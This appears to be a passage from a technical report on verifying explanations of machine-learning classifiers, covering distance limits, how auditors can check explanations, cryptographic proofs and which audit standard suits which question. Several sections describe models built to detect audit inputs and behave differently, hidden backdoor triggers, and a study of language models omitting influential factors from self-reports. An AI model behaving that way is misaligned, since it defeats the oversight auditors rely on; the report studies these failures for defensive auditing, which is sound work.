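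Training a network to be robust makes useful explanations harder to get at small distances. De Palma and colleagues used networks trained to resist changes of up to 0.2 on MNIST and 2/255 on CIFAR-10, but computed explanations at 0.25 on MNIST and at 8/255 or 16/255 on CIFAR-10. At the training distances, many of the explanations would probably have been empty. Useful explanations of a more robust network therefore have to cover larger changes, including inputs that are less close to the original.

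However, no choice of ε makes every explanation empty. *The Pros and Cons of Adversarial Robustness* proves that any classifier with real-valued features and more than one possible output has inputs with counterexamples at arbitrarily small distances. These inputs lie on the boundary between classes. For example, one classifier has a single feature and outputs 1 when that feature is at least about 0.6946. It outputs 1 for both 0.7 and 0.695, but at ε = 0.005 the explanation for 0.7 is empty, while the explanation for 0.695 has to fix the feature.

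### Does a small distance mean a small change?

Pixel distance is a poor measure of how different two images look to a person. Shifting a handwritten digit one pixel to the right can switch some pixels at the edge of each stroke from black to white. The l∞ distance is then close to its maximum, though the digit looks the same. A guarantee at ε = 0.05 does not cover this ordinary variation, but it does cover faint random noise that a scanner might never produce.

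Text needs a different approach because words do not vary continuously. Wu and colleagues adapted their definition from a 2021 method by La Malfa and colleagues, which lets each free word be replaced only by one of the k closest words in the model's numerical representation. With ten options for each of 15 free words, there are 10^15 completions, so the guarantee still covers far more sentences than anyone could test separately. But words that occur in similar contexts often have similar representations, so "good" may have "bad" as a neighbor. That swap should change a sentiment classifier's prediction, so it would be odd to count the change against an explanation.

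Tables that mix numbers and categories raise a further problem. Suppose a lender scales income to run from 0 to 1, codes the result of each credit check as 0 or 1, and sets an l∞ limit of 0.1. A result can't change by 0.1, so all results stay the same whether or not the explanation fixes them. The explanation might name only income, even if a single failed check would lead to a refusal. A limit of 1 instead lets every result and the applicant's income take any value. Izza and Marques-Silva note that a Hamming limit below 1 is also pointless for categorical features because it allows no changes.

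Software can also treat the codes as ordinary numbers, so a credit record could take the impossible value of 0.9. FAME can let a categorical feature take any permitted value, whatever the limit for numerical features. But it represents each feature as a continuous range, and if a category is stored as several yes-or-no entries, each entry gets its own range. The proof must then also hold for impossible inputs, such as one with two months selected at once, so it may fail for a set of features that is sufficient for all real inputs.

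Even for numerical features, the distance depends on how the lender scales them. If ages in the data run from 18 to 98 and incomes from zero to $1 million, a limit ε of 5% of each range allows a change of four years in age or $50,000 in income. Adding one applicant with an income of $10 million would raise the allowed change in income to $500,000. The same ε would give a much stronger guarantee about income, though the lender's classifier had not changed.

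A nearby input can also be impossible. The unmarried husband from the census example differs from the married one in a single feature, so any Hamming limit that allows a change includes him. Such a limit therefore can't ensure that counterexamples come from the real data distribution, which Wu and colleagues suggest an appropriate ε can do. A background constraint would exclude the unmarried husband, and Izza and Marques-Silva (2024) show how to add one to the search for adversarial examples.

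Distant inputs can be realistic, too. In the lender example, income alone guarantees approval within a Hamming distance of 4. The newcomers in the previous section have five bad records each, so they are at a distance of 5. The guarantee is correct, but it covers none of the applicants for whom the explanation fails.

### Choosing the distance

Researchers have used very different limits for the same kind of data. On GTSRB traffic signs, ε ranges from 0.005 in VeriX to 0.15 for one network in Izza and Marques-Silva's 2024 work on contrastive explanations. They set ε separately for each network and used 0.008 for another. Boumazouza and colleagues copied their ε values from VeriX+ to allow a direct comparison. Narodytska and colleagues, in their 2019 counts, treated an input as "nearby" if it differed on up to half of the free features.

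None of these works gives a rule for deriving ε from the task. Huang and Marques-Silva say only that it depends on how many inputs the explanation should cover or how much robustness the user wants. Wu and colleagues call the choice "non-trivial" because a large ε can leave very few pixels free and a small one can free them all. For one image of a zero, they map which pixels become free as ε falls from 100% to 5%. At 1%, every pixel is free. The map lets users see the effect of ε before choosing it.

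Boumazouza and colleagues describe the opposite relationship, writing that explanation size is "inversely related" to ε. But they explain this by saying that larger distances loosen their bounds, which would make explanations longer, as in the map.

Known measurement error can justify a particular limit. If a lender's income figures are accurate to within 2%, it makes sense to ask whether an error of that size could change a decision. This approach sets a separate limit for each feature, which also avoids comparing dollars with years or credit records. It doesn't help with features that have no obvious margin of error, such as marital status.

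Another option is to report the largest distance at which a fixed set is sufficient. For the classifier with three features, the explanation would be that x1 is enough as long as neither of the other features moves by more than 1. If a fixed set fails at some distance, it also fails at every larger one, so a search can keep halving the range of possible limits. Ten calls to a complete robustness checker narrow the answer to about a thousandth of the original range. For the large image networks above, though, many calls would time out, and the search would find only a distance known to be safe.

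## What can an auditor verify about an explanation supplied by someone else?

*Auditing Local Explanations is Hard* (Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg, 2024) describes a company that uses machine learning to screen job applications. The company benefits from looking fair and controls both the model and the software that explains the model's decisions. A regulator or applicant who doubts an explanation might have access to the model itself, permission to query it, or only a set of past decisions with their explanations. The table shows what an auditor can establish in each case.

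| Auditor has | Worst-case entailment | Precision | Distance limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model's internals | A solver can refute or confirm it, if it finishes | Computed for some models, otherwise estimated | A robustness checker can refute or confirm it, if it finishes |
| Unlimited queries | One counterexample refutes it; confirming it takes every completion | Estimated under a distribution the auditor chooses | One counterexample refutes it; confirming it takes every completion within the limit |
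| Past decisions and explanations | A recorded counterexample refutes it; nothing confirms it | Estimated if enough cases match the explanation | A recorded counterexample within the limit refutes it; nothing confirms it |

A background constraint only changes which completions count, so an auditor who relies on queries or past decisions ignores counterexamples that violate it.

An auditor with access to the model's internals doesn't have to trust the supplier's explanation method. The auditor can use the solver checks described earlier to determine whether a supplied fixed set guarantees the prediction, and one more check per feature to determine whether the set is minimal. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) notes that this works for many kinds of model, though it can take too long for neural networks. The auditor also has to confirm that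 the supplier uses this model for its decisions.

### Unlimited queries

An auditor who can only submit inputs and read predictions can refute a worst-case guarantee with one counterexample, but can confirm it only by testing every completion of the fixed features. Even if all but one of the completions keep the prediction, the last could still change it. If the fixed set leaves 30 yes-or-no features free, confirmation takes about 1.07 billion queries. If a free feature is continuous, no finite number of queries is enough.

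A small Hamming limit makes confirmation feasible. With 30 free yes-or-no features, only 466 completions differ from the explained input on two features or fewer, so an auditor can try them all.

Knowing something about the model's structure can help even more. A classifier is monotonic if raising a feature never lowers its output. The lender's classifier in the earlier examples is monotonic, because a better income or credit record never turns an approval into a refusal. To check whether an adequate income and a clean first record guarantee approval, an auditor can set the other four records all to bad, then all to clean. The lender approves both applicants, so it must also approve the 14 completions in between.

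*Explanations for Monotonic Classifiers* (Marques-Silva, Gerspacher and colleagues, 2021) uses this property to compute explanations from queries alone. *Logic-Based Explainability in Machine Learning* (2022) describes the algorithm, which frees one feature at a time and compares the predictions for the lowest and highest completions. This takes about two queries per feature. But the auditor has to know that the classifier is monotonic, and queries to an unrestricted black box cannot establish that either.

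An auditor can also use queries to confirm that an explanation contains no unnecessary features, if the supplier provides the right counterexamples. For {x1, x2}, the lender could supply one refused applicant who has a clean first record but an inadequate income, and another who has an adequate income but five bad records. Two queries then show that neither feature can be dropped, but not that the pair is sufficient.

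An auditor can check precision by sampling completions and comparing the result with the supplier's figure. This takes about 740 samples for one rule, as noted earlier. The supplier must state which distribution it used, or a difference between the two figures may only mean that the auditor sampled from a different distribution.

An auditor with a limited budget also has to decide which features to test. *How the Audit Rule Shapes Faithful Factor Explanations in LLMs* (2026) studies language models that report which factors influenced their answers. Choosing checks based on the report can create an incentive to omit an influential factor. Reserving a small part of the budget for checks that don't depend on the report removes this incentive without increasing the total budget. In the lender's case, the auditor would test some randomly chosen features that the explanation omits.

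### Models that treat artificial inputs differently

Sampling can mislead an auditor if the model behaves differently on the samples than on real cases. Slack, Hilgard and colleagues demonstrated this in *Fooling LIME and SHAP* (2019). LIME and SHAP test a model on altered inputs, many of which look quite unlike real data. The team built models that based their decisions on race or gender alone for inputs that looked real and used a harmless rule for the others.

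The table shows how often the explanation shifted importance from race or gender to the harmless feature. The last two columns show how often the disguised model gave the same output as the discriminatory one on real test cases. The team built a separate disguised model for each explanation method.

| Dataset | LIME misled | SHAP misled | Agreement, LIME disguise | Agreement, SHAP disguise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
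| COMPAS | 100% | 84% | 100% | 91% |
| Communities and crime | 100% | 100% | 100% | 75% |
| German credit | 91% | 85% | 100% | 80% |

The disguise worked only when the model could tell altered inputs from real ones fairly accurately. Slack and colleagues list Anchors among the methods that rely on altered inputs, but they did not test it. For tables, Anchors overwrites a few features in real rows, whereas LIME adds random noise to every feature, so Anchors' samples may be harder to recognize.

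The same trick can inflate sampled precision. Suppose a lender's model refuses every real application from the north and accepts all others, but decides by income when an application looks artificial. The lender refuses a northern applicant with a low income and explains that the income was too low. To test this explanation, an auditor draws altered applications with a low income, half of them from the north. The model classifies 95% of them as artificial and refuses them all, and it refuses half of the rest, so the sampled precision is 0.975. If half of the real applicants with a low income live in the north, the precision on real applications is only 0.5.

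More samples would not help, and neither would an exact calculation under a distribution of mostly unrealistic inputs. The rule is harder to hide from a worst-case test. A low-income applicant from the south whose application looks real is a counterexample, so "low income" fails the test. If moving the refused applicant south would leave the application looking real, every abductive explanation of the refusal must include the district. The test would also expose the rule under a background constraint that excludes artificial inputs but keeps the real ones.

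A distance-restricted guarantee holds for every input it covers, but most of those inputs may be artificial. Auditors who rely on sampling can best protect themselves by using real applications, because the lender can't treat those differently without changing its actual decisions.

### Auditing a feature instead of an explanation

An auditor may mainly want to know whether a model ever uses a particular feature, such as a home ZIP code that could stand in for race. A correct explanation of one decision doesn't show this. For example, an adequate income and a clean first record guarantee the lender's approval, but the third record still decides the outcome for an applicant with no other clean record.

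In *XAudit*, Yadav, Moshkovitz and Chaudhuri (2022) study how much explanations help an auditor detect whether a model is sensitive to a feature, meaning that two inputs that differ only in that feature can get different predictions. The auditor chooses inputs, and the supplier returns a prediction and a truthful explanation for each. If more than a fraction ε of all pairs that differ only in that feature get different predictions, the auditor must detect the sensitivity with probability at least 1 − δ. If no pair does, the auditor must never report sensitivity.

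| Model | Explanation | Worst-case number of queries |
|---|---|---|
| Any | None | Order (1/ε) · log(1/δ) random pairs |
| Linear | Nearest input with another prediction | 1 |
| Linear | Anchor | Order d · log(1/ε) for d features |
| Decision tree | Path through the tree | Order V for V nodes |

For ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, random testing takes about 300 pairs. With a linear classifier, the auditor needs only the nearest input with a different prediction. The shortest path across the boundary changes each feature in proportion to its weight, so any feature that stays the same has a weight of zero.

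An anchor can be true and still give the auditor no new information. Suppose the auditor knows that a lender approves everyone whose income is above some threshold, but doesn't know that the threshold is $50,000. The auditor asks about an applicant who earns $60,000, and the lender approves. The anchor "income from $60,000 to $100,000" is correct, but the auditor could already deduce it from the approval. From "income from $51,000 to $100,000", the auditor would have learned that the threshold is below $51,000. Both anchors have a precision of 1, so precision doesn't measure how much the auditor learns from an anchor. The second has wider coverage, but a supplier who wants to reveal little can choose the first.

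The same can happen with any number of features. For a linear classifier whose boundary passes through the origin, multiplying an input by a positive number never changes the prediction. An anchor that covers only positive multiples of one input therefore adds nothing to what the auditor knows. In the worst case, auditing with anchors takes about as many queries as learning the whole classifier without them.

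More typical anchors helped in experiments. On the income data, the auditor needed less than half as many queries to estimate the model's weights equally well. But these anchors were boxes of a fixed size around each query, and the auditor used only the points in them that had the right prediction. The result may therefore overstate how much the rules that Anchors actually returns would help.

Auditing path explanations for decision trees also took far fewer queries than the worst case. For an income model with 188 nodes, the auditor needed 11 queries on average, compared with 248 for random testing. For a credit model with 1,030 nodes, the averages were 54 and 905.

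All these savings depend on truthful explanations. If the supplier's predictions are correct but its anchors may be false, the auditor must check the anchors by sampling. Checking one anchor's precision to within one percentage point with 95% confidence takes about 18,000 samples, far more than the 300 pairs needed to test the feature directly at ε = 0.01. Yadav and colleagues therefore recommend auditing without explanations when the supplier is likely to lie. If the supplier answers every query from a different model than the one it uses, the auditor cannot detect this with any number of queries.

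### Only past decisions and explanations

Customers who pool their decisions and explanations cannot choose what to test. *Framework for Evaluating Faithfulness of Local Explanations* (Dasgupta, Frost and Moshkovitz, 2022) proposes two measures for this situation. Consistency is the probability that someone who receives the same explanation also gets the same prediction. Sufficiency is the probability that someone to whom the explanation applies gets the same prediction, even if that person receives a different explanation. An anchor's local sufficiency equals its precision over the distribution of real cases. Global sufficiency is the average local sufficiency over all explained cases.

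One anchor for the income data was the explanation for 2,364 people. The model predicted a low income for all of them, so the anchor's estimated consistency was 1. But its conditions applied to 7,438 people, and the model made the opposite prediction for 389 of them, so its estimated sufficiency was 0.95. An auditor who compared only people with identical explanations would have missed these exceptions.

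Dasgupta and colleagues estimate average sufficiency from recorded cases. For each case, they find the other cases that satisfy its explanation and calculate the share with the same prediction. A case scores zero if no other case satisfies its explanation. They then average the scores. They estimate consistency the same way, but compare each case only with others that received the identical explanation.

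The mean squared error of this estimate is at most

4/n + (Σ p(π) · e^(−(n−1)q(π)))²

where n is the number of recorded cases, p(π) is the share of cases that receive explanation π, and q(π) is the share that count as matching it. The second term is large when many explanations match almost no other cases. The number of cases needed therefore grows with the number of different explanations.

An experiment with decision trees shows this effect. The trees served as their own explanations, so their true sufficiency was 1. For a tree with 64 leaves, a few samples gave an accurate estimate. For one with 2,048 leaves, the estimate reached 0.9 only after 4,300 samples. Another explainer highlighted every word of each movie review. Its true sufficiency was also 1, but its estimated sufficiency was zero because no two reviews were the same.

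A better formula can't solve this problem in general. Dasgupta and colleagues prove that two explainers can give identical explanations on every finite sample, with probability 1, even though one has a sufficiency of 1 and the other 0.5. This can happen when every explanation in the sample is different from the others.

The results also apply only to the population the cases came from. When the team split the income data into two groups with different shares of high earners, Anchors had the highest consistency of four methods in one group and SHAP did in the other.

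Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg's auditor estimates the share of cases whose explanations fail too often. For anchors, an explanation fails too often if its error, 1 minus its precision, is at least a chosen limit γ. The two object to averages because an average can't distinguish a few terrible explanations from many mediocre ones.

The difficulty depends on how many data points each explanation covers. Let λ be the smallest coverage of any explanation. The theorem says that for every auditing method there are a classifier and an explainer for which the method gives a wrong estimate at least a third of the time, unless it has more than about

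1/(ε · λ^(1−cε))

cases, where ε is the permitted error and c is a constant. For small ε, this is roughly proportional to 1/λ. The reason is that an auditor can judge an explanation only from cases it covers. If an anchor covers 1% of applicants, collecting 740 matching cases takes about 74,000 decisions.

The proof assumes that λ, the minimum coverage of the explanations, is smaller than the square of one of the permitted errors, and that this error is below 1/48. It therefore concerns cases where the minimum coverage is less than about 0.04%. Anchors for tabular data often cover far more, and Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg consider them auditable when there are few features. But even if the average coverage is a few percent, some rules may cover much less, and λ depends on the narrowest rule.

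They also prove that an auditor can succeed with on the order of 1/ε₂² + 1/(λγ²ε₁²) cases, ignoring logarithmic factors, where ε₁ is the relative tolerance on γ and ε₂ is the permitted error in the estimated share. For λ = 0.01, γ = 0.05 and ε₁ = 0.1, the second term is four million. This is only an upper bound, but even fairly broad explanations may require more decisions than a group of customers could collect.

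Auditing explanations can be infeasible when the data are high-dimensional. In one example, the data lie on three concentric spheres, and the explanations are linear rules that apply within a ball. For a point on the outer sphere, the explanation either fails on at least a sixth of the data it covers or covers at most 3^(1−d) of all data, where d is the number of features. With 20 features, that bound is less than one in a billion. Image anchors have a similar problem, since almost no other real photograph contains the same patches. *Learning Conditional Averages* (2026) gives further theoretical support for the negative result, including for anchors.

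Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg conclude that groups of users are "never in the position to audit explanations". That seems too strong for tabular data with few features. Their theorem also concerns estimating how many explanations fail, but one recorded counterexample is enough to refute a single guarantee. Users can also refute a guarantee without a counterexample by finding two explanations that conflict, as Siala and colleagues did with anchors.

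### Proofs that keep the model secret

Cryptography can give an auditor some assurance without revealing the model's weights. A commitment is a string that binds the supplier to a particular model. A zero-knowledge proof then shows that a calculation with that model's weights was correct.

*ExpProof* (Yadav, Laufer and colleagues, 2025) applies this to LIME. The lender commits to its model before it receives any applications. With each decision, it sends the applicant an explanation and a proof that the decision and explanation came from the committed model. LIME needs random samples, and a dishonest lender could pick ones that suit it, so the lender and the applicant each contribute a random number. A fixed function turns the two numbers into samples that neither could choose alone.

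For neural networks with two hidden layers of 16 neurons, producing a proof took at most about 1.5 minutes, and checking it took 0.12 seconds. Each explanation used 300 samples. Adapting the networks to the cryptographic software reduced their accuracy by about one percentage point.

The proof prevents the lender from switching models or tampering with the explanation. It doesn't show that LIME's explanation is faithful to the model, and Yadav and colleagues acknowledge that a lender could train a model to produce innocent-looking explanations. A lender could therefore commit to a disguised model like those of Slack and colleagues, then give a valid proof of a misleading explanation. The same technique could presumably prove that someone calculated an anchor's sampled precision correctly, but the figure would still depend on the distribution chosen for sampling.

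A supplier may also give auditors different answers than it gives other users. In *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* (2026), the supplier commits to a database, and the auditor retrieves entries without revealing which ones. This makes it hard for the supplier to tailor its answers to an audit, but it does not expose a model that treats certain inputs differently no matter who submits them.

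*Certified but Private* (Zhong, Merbaum and colleagues, 2026) presents PANDA, a system that proves a property of the model itself, namely that every input within a given distance of a public input gets the same prediction. The supplier calculates a range for each neuron, as in the bound calculations above, and proves that each step was valid. For a network with 2.9 million parameters, this took just under four minutes on average, and checking the proof took about ten seconds. An earlier system, *FairProof* (2024), could handle only about 100 parameters.

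In this report's terms, PANDA proves that the empty set is a distance-restricted explanation. The method should extend to other sets of fixed features by giving those features a range of zero, though Zhong and colleagues did not test this. As with the earlier range calculations, an explanation may still be valid if the proof fails.

The proof covers a version of the network with rounded numbers, and Zhong and colleagues tested only empirically how closely that version matches the original. The reported times also come from simpler protocols that do not yet hide all the private information. They expect full secrecy to increase the supplier's computation time by a small constant factor.

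### Certificates that an outsider can check

An auditor who can see the model may still have good reason to distrust the supplier's solver. Solvers have bugs and rounding errors that, according to *Proof-Carrying Neuro-Symbolic Code* (2025), someone could exploit maliciously. If the solver reports that no counterexample exists, the auditor can ask for a certificate of the kind mentioned earlier and check it with a simpler program.

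*Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* (2025) describes how such certificates work for neural networks. The solver divides the problem into cases, such as by whether a neuron is on or off, until the constraints in every case contradict each other. Suppose one case requires y ≤ x, x ≤ 2 and y ≥ 3. Adding the first two gives y ≤ 2, which contradicts the third. The certificate lists the cases and shows how to combine the constraints in each, so the checker only has to do the arithmetic and confirm that no case is missing.

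An abductive explanation with k features needs only one such certificate to prove that the fixed set is sufficient. k counterexamples, one for each feature, prove that the set is minimal.

The checker must be correct too. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025) reports that the solver Marabou can produce certificates and that it includes a program to check them. Researchers have since built a checker with its own proof of correctness, which *Proof-Carrying Neuro-Symbolic Code* calls the first for neural network verification. The auditor still needs the model's weights to confirm that the formula matches the deployed model.

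One can also prove the explanation algorithm correct once, instead of certifying every result. Hurault and Marques-Silva did this for monotonic classifiers in *Certified Logic-Based Explainable AI*, using Coq, a program that checks mathematical proofs. They then extracted working code from the proofs, so the explanations it computes are guaranteed to be correct. *Certified Enumeration of AI Explanations* (Contet, Defourné and Hurault, 2025) extends this work to listing explanations, again for monotonic classifiers. The guarantee holds only if the classifier is monotonic, which someone still has to establish.

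## Which standard does each kind of audit need?

The right standard depends on what the auditor wants to find out. Even for the same lender and model, a counterexample can settle one question and be irrelevant to another. The table lists the recommended standard for each of five common audit questions.

| Audit question | Completions that count | Failures tolerated | Standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did the stated reasons settle this refusal? | Every possible application that shares the stated facts | None | Worst-case entailment |
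| How often does a stated reason hold? | Real applications that share the stated facts | A share chosen in advance | Precision on real cases |
| Could a protected attribute change an outcome? | Every application that differs only in protected attributes | None | Worst-case entailment, with all other features fixed |
| Is a perception system stable? | Every image within the stated tolerance | None | Distance limit, with no features fixed |
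| Can a rare combination trigger unexpected behavior? | Every input the software accepts | None, apart from listed exceptions | Worst-case entailment |

### Did the stated reasons settle a refusal?

The lender in the earlier examples approves applicants who have an adequate income and at least one clean record out of five. Suppose it refuses someone with an adequate income and five bad records. The only abductive explanation is that all five records are bad, since one clean record would have been enough for approval.

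Now suppose the lender's explanation names only the first four records. Among applicants with those four bad records, 80% have an inadequate income and, independently, 80% have a bad fifth record. The lender refuses 96% of them, so the shorter explanation passes a threshold of 0.95. But if the fifth record is bad only because of a clerical error, correcting it would lead to approval. The applicant has little reason to check that record, because the explanation leaves it out.

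Worst-case entailment prevents this mistake. If the stated facts guarantee the refusal, an error in any other fact cannot have caused it, so the applicant can concentrate on checking the stated facts. A background constraint can rule out impossible combinations of facts but should not rule out rare ones, because the applicant may have one of them.

A reason that guarantees a decision can still mislead if there are others. If an applicant with an inadequate income and five bad records is refused, the refusal has two abductive explanations: the income alone, and the five records together. An applicant told only about the income might find a better-paid job, apply again and be refused because of the records.

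*On The Reasons Behind Decisions*, by Adnan Darwiche and Auguste Hirth, offers more careful wording for such cases. A decision is made "because" of certain facts only if they are its sole sufficient reason, so "refused because of your income" would be wrong here. The lender could instead say, "You would have been refused even if your first record had been clean, because your income was inadequate." Such a sentence is correct if, once the facts in the "even if" part are changed, the facts after "because" are the sole sufficient reason. With a clean first record, the five-record explanation no longer applies, and income is the only sufficient reason left.

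The lender should also give this applicant a contrastive explanation, namely that an adequate income and any one clean record would have led to approval.

### How often does a stated reason hold?

A lender might advertise that an adequate income is enough for approval in 97% of cases. To check this, an auditor can run the current model on past applications from people with an adequate income. If the model refuses 60 of 2,000 applications, the estimated precision is 97%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 96.3% to 97.7%. The auditor doesn't need to know whether these people repaid their loans, because the claim is only about the model's decisions.

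A worst-case test would be the wrong choice here because it would reject the claim over a single refusal, even though the claim allows for refusals and describes them accurately. Precision under a uniform distribution would also be wrong, even if computed exactly, because the advertisement is about real applicants.

The tolerable failure rate depends on how people use the claim. A 3% refusal rate may be acceptable in an advertisement, but not to someone about to put down a nonrefundable deposit on a house. The auditor should also calculate precision separately for groups that might fare worse.

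The figure also needs a date. If the lender starts advertising to students, its applicants will change, and the precision can change even if the model stays the same.

### Could a protected attribute change an outcome?

A protected feature is one that should not affect a decision, such as sex or ethnicity. Darwiche and Hirth call a decision biased if changing only protected features could change the decision. They call a classifier biased if it makes at least one biased decision.

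Their example is a college that admits applicants with good grades if they also passed the entrance exam, are male, or come from a rich hometown. Sex and hometown are protected attributes.

| Applicant | Good grades | Passed exam | Male | Rich hometown | Decision | Sufficient reasons |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bob | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Admit | Grades and sex; grades and hometown |
| Lisa | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Admit | Grades and exam; grades and hometown |
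| Heather | Yes | No | No | Yes | Admit | Grades and hometown |
| Nancy | Yes | No | No | No | Refuse | Exam, sex and hometown |

A decision is biased exactly when all its sufficient reasons contain a protected feature. If one contains none, it still holds after any change to the protected features, so the decision can't change. Conversely, if no such change can flip the decision, the unprotected features together guarantee it, and some minimal subset of them is a sufficient reason.

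Bob's admission counts as biased under this test, even though the two reasons for it contain different protected features. Changing only his sex or only his hometown would not affect the decision, but changing both produces Nancy's application, which the college refuses. An auditor who varied one attribute at a time would miss the bias in Bob's case.

Lisa's admission is unbiased because her grades and exam result guarantee it, but her other sufficient reason proves that the classifier is biased. That reason consists of her grades and hometown. Together they guarantee admission, but her grades alone do not, since a sufficient reason includes only what it needs. So there must be an applicant with good grades whom the college refuses but would admit if they came from a rich hometown. Nancy and Heather are a pair of applicants who differ only in hometown and receive different decisions.

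These tests can give the wrong result if the list of reasons is incomplete. If Lisa's list left out the reason "grades and exam", her admission would look biased. If it left out "grades and hometown", the auditor would miss the evidence against the classifier. Darwiche and Hirth warn that the method Shih and colleagues used in 2018 to list explanations can miss some. Suppose a classifier says yes when X and Z are both true, or when Y is true and Z is false. For an input with all three true, one sufficient reason is X and Z, and the other is X and Y. The older method may find only X and Z. If Z is protected, the decision then looks biased when it isn't.

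Their own method computes all the reasons at once, starting from a decision diagram or a similar circuit. Wherever the circuit branches on a feature, the method adds a third option, in which the conditions of both branches hold and the feature doesn't matter. It then deletes every option that requires a value the explained input doesn't have. In the example, "X and Z, or Y and not Z" gains the option "X and Y". The method then deletes "Y and not Z", which leaves the two sufficient reasons. This takes time proportional to the size of the circuit, even if there are exponentially many reasons. However, building the circuit can be very hard, as the earlier results on decision diagrams showed.

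An auditor who only wants a verdict on one decision doesn't need the full list. The auditor can fix every unprotected feature and check whether any change to the protected ones flips the decision. With two yes-or-no protected attributes, this takes at most three queries besides the original. To test the whole classifier, the auditor can use a solver to search for two inputs that have the same unprotected features but get different predictions.

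A precision threshold would be a poor substitute because a rule with a precision of 0.95 can omit a protected attribute even if that attribute changes up to 5% of the decisions the rule covers.

Even the strict test depends on which features the auditor treats as protected. A model that never receives an applicant's race passes automatically, even if it uses home ZIP codes as a stand-in. The auditor can fix this by adding ZIP code to the protected features, though some lenders might object that location has legitimate uses. A model that passes could still approve groups at different rates, because approval also depends on income and credit records, which can differ between groups.

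Background constraints can hide bias too. Suppose a model favors men, and a constraint requires every "husband" to be male. Changing only the sex of a man recorded as a husband would produce an input the constraint rules out, so his decision would pass the test. The auditor should let household relationship change along with sex.

### Is a perception system stable?

Suppose the lender uses a neural network to read income figures from scanned pay slips, and the scanner can change the brightness of each pixel by up to 2%. The auditor wants to know whether such a change could alter a reading. This is a distance-restricted check with no pixels fixed. The best result is an empty explanation, which proves that no change within the 2% limit can alter the reading.

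Worst-case entailment over all images would be useless for this purpose because, with no pixels fixed, a network could pass only if it gave the same reading for every image.

Whether sampling is enough depends on where the changes come from. A network might read all 1,000 randomly altered slips correctly even though one chosen pattern of faint changes would make it read a 3 as an 8. If the only threat is random scanner noise that engineers have measured, such a pattern may practically never occur, and precision under that noise is a reasonable standard. If applicants can alter their own slips, the auditor needs a worst-case guarantee, because an applicant could use such a pattern deliberately.

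The changes an audit allows should match the changes that can really occur. A dimming lamp darkens all pixels together, while the usual distance limit lets some pixels darken and others brighten. A proof under the distance limit also covers the dimming, but a counterexample may darken some pixels and brighten others in a pattern no lamp could produce. The auditor can avoid this by adding a single brightness variable to every pixel and checking the variable's whole range. Shifts and rotations need their own variables.

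Each proof gives certainty only about changes to one image, so a claim about future pay slips still requires sampling. If the proof succeeds for each of 300 randomly chosen slips, the auditor can be 95% confident that it would succeed for at least 99% of similar slips.

### Can a rare combination trigger unexpected behavior?

Suppose someone has modified the lender's model to approve any application with a secret pattern in 20 yes-or-no fields, whatever the applicant's income. A uniformly random application has about a one-in-a-million chance of containing the pattern, so an auditor would need about 3.1 million samples for a 95% chance of drawing it at least once. Past applications may not contain the pattern if no one who knows it has used it yet.

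Precision is therefore almost worthless for this question. An estimate of 0.999999 would be correct and would still miss the only fact that matters.

A solver can search for the pattern directly, but the auditor first has to define what counts as unexpected. For example, the auditor might set a rule that an inadequate income always leads to refusal. Checking this rule is an ordinary test of worst-case entailment, with income fixed at "inadequate" and every other feature free to vary. Any counterexample is an application that triggers the hidden approval.

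Checking the explanations of individual decisions would not be enough to rule out a trigger. The guarantee that an adequate income and a clean first record lead to approval covers only a quarter of the original lender's possible inputs, and a trigger could lie in the rest. A distance limit has the same weakness, because the trigger may differ from the explained application on many features.

The auditor should accept only background constraints that the software enforces. A constraint mined from past records could rule out the combination the auditor is looking for. Some exceptions may be deliberate, such as a program for applicants whose parents guarantee the loan. The auditor can list these, exclude them and run the search again to see whether there are others.

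### When is a guarantee worth its cost?

Marques-Silva argues that rigor is the top priority when explanations concern high-risk or safety-critical decisions, and that methods without guarantees create distrust there. He warns that feature sets from methods such as Anchors can mislead decision makers by overlooking critical features. The applicant with an error in the fifth credit record shows how this could happen.

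The objections from earlier sections are that guaranteed explanations are long and take a lot of computation to find, and that a good short explanation can fail the guarantee because of inputs nobody will ever submit.

The objection about length applies mainly to explanations that people have to read. When an auditor asks whether a protected attribute could matter or a hidden trigger exists, the solver returns yes or no, perhaps with one counterexample. The auditor has no more to read for a model with a thousand features than for one with ten.

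Marques-Silva argues that theoretical hardness need not matter in practice. His example is the simplex algorithm, a standard method for linear optimization, which can take exponential time in the worst case but hardly ever does. He also concedes that formal methods scale poorly to complex models. This may not matter much for a lender whose model uses about twenty features, because solvers explained boosted trees of that size quickly in the earlier tests. A lender that prefers a large neural network has arguably chosen to make its decisions harder to audit, and should have to show that the gain in accuracy justifies this.

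Inputs that nobody will submit are irrelevant to how often a reason holds in practice, but they can be central to a search for hidden triggers. So the objection to counting them is sometimes right, and calling a system "high-risk" doesn't determine which standard an audit needs. Even if the stakes were very high, proving that one refused applicant exists would not show a bank's customers how common such refusals are.

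### What EU law requires

EU law gives people a right to an explanation of some automated decisions, but the texts that create this right don't name a standard of sufficiency.

The leading case is *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), from the Court of Justice of the European Union. A mobile phone company refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet had found her creditworthiness too low. The agency told her that it had given certain personal data "equal weighting", but the information it provided suggested that she was creditworthy. An Austrian court found this explanation inadequate, and a later dispute over how to enforce that finding reached the EU court.

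The case concerned the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in decisions based solely on automated processing. The Court of Justice of the European Union held that this includes an explanation of the procedure and principles "actually applied" to the person's data. The explanation must be concise and easy to understand, so neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step is enough. Its main purpose is to let people express their views on the decision and contest it.

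For credit profiling, the Court suggested that the Austrian court could find it enough to tell people how far a change in their data would have led to a different result, but it did not require this. Such an explanation resembles a contrastive explanation more than a sufficient one. The refused applicant with an adequate income and five bad records could learn that one clean record would have led to approval.

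The judgment doesn't mention precision or require an explanation to hold for every possible input. A description of a procedure the company didn't use would fail the "actually applied" test, but it's unclear whether a rule that holds for 95% of applicants would pass. The judgment also requires explanations to be concise, so it's hard to interpret it as requiring an abductive explanation with dozens of features.

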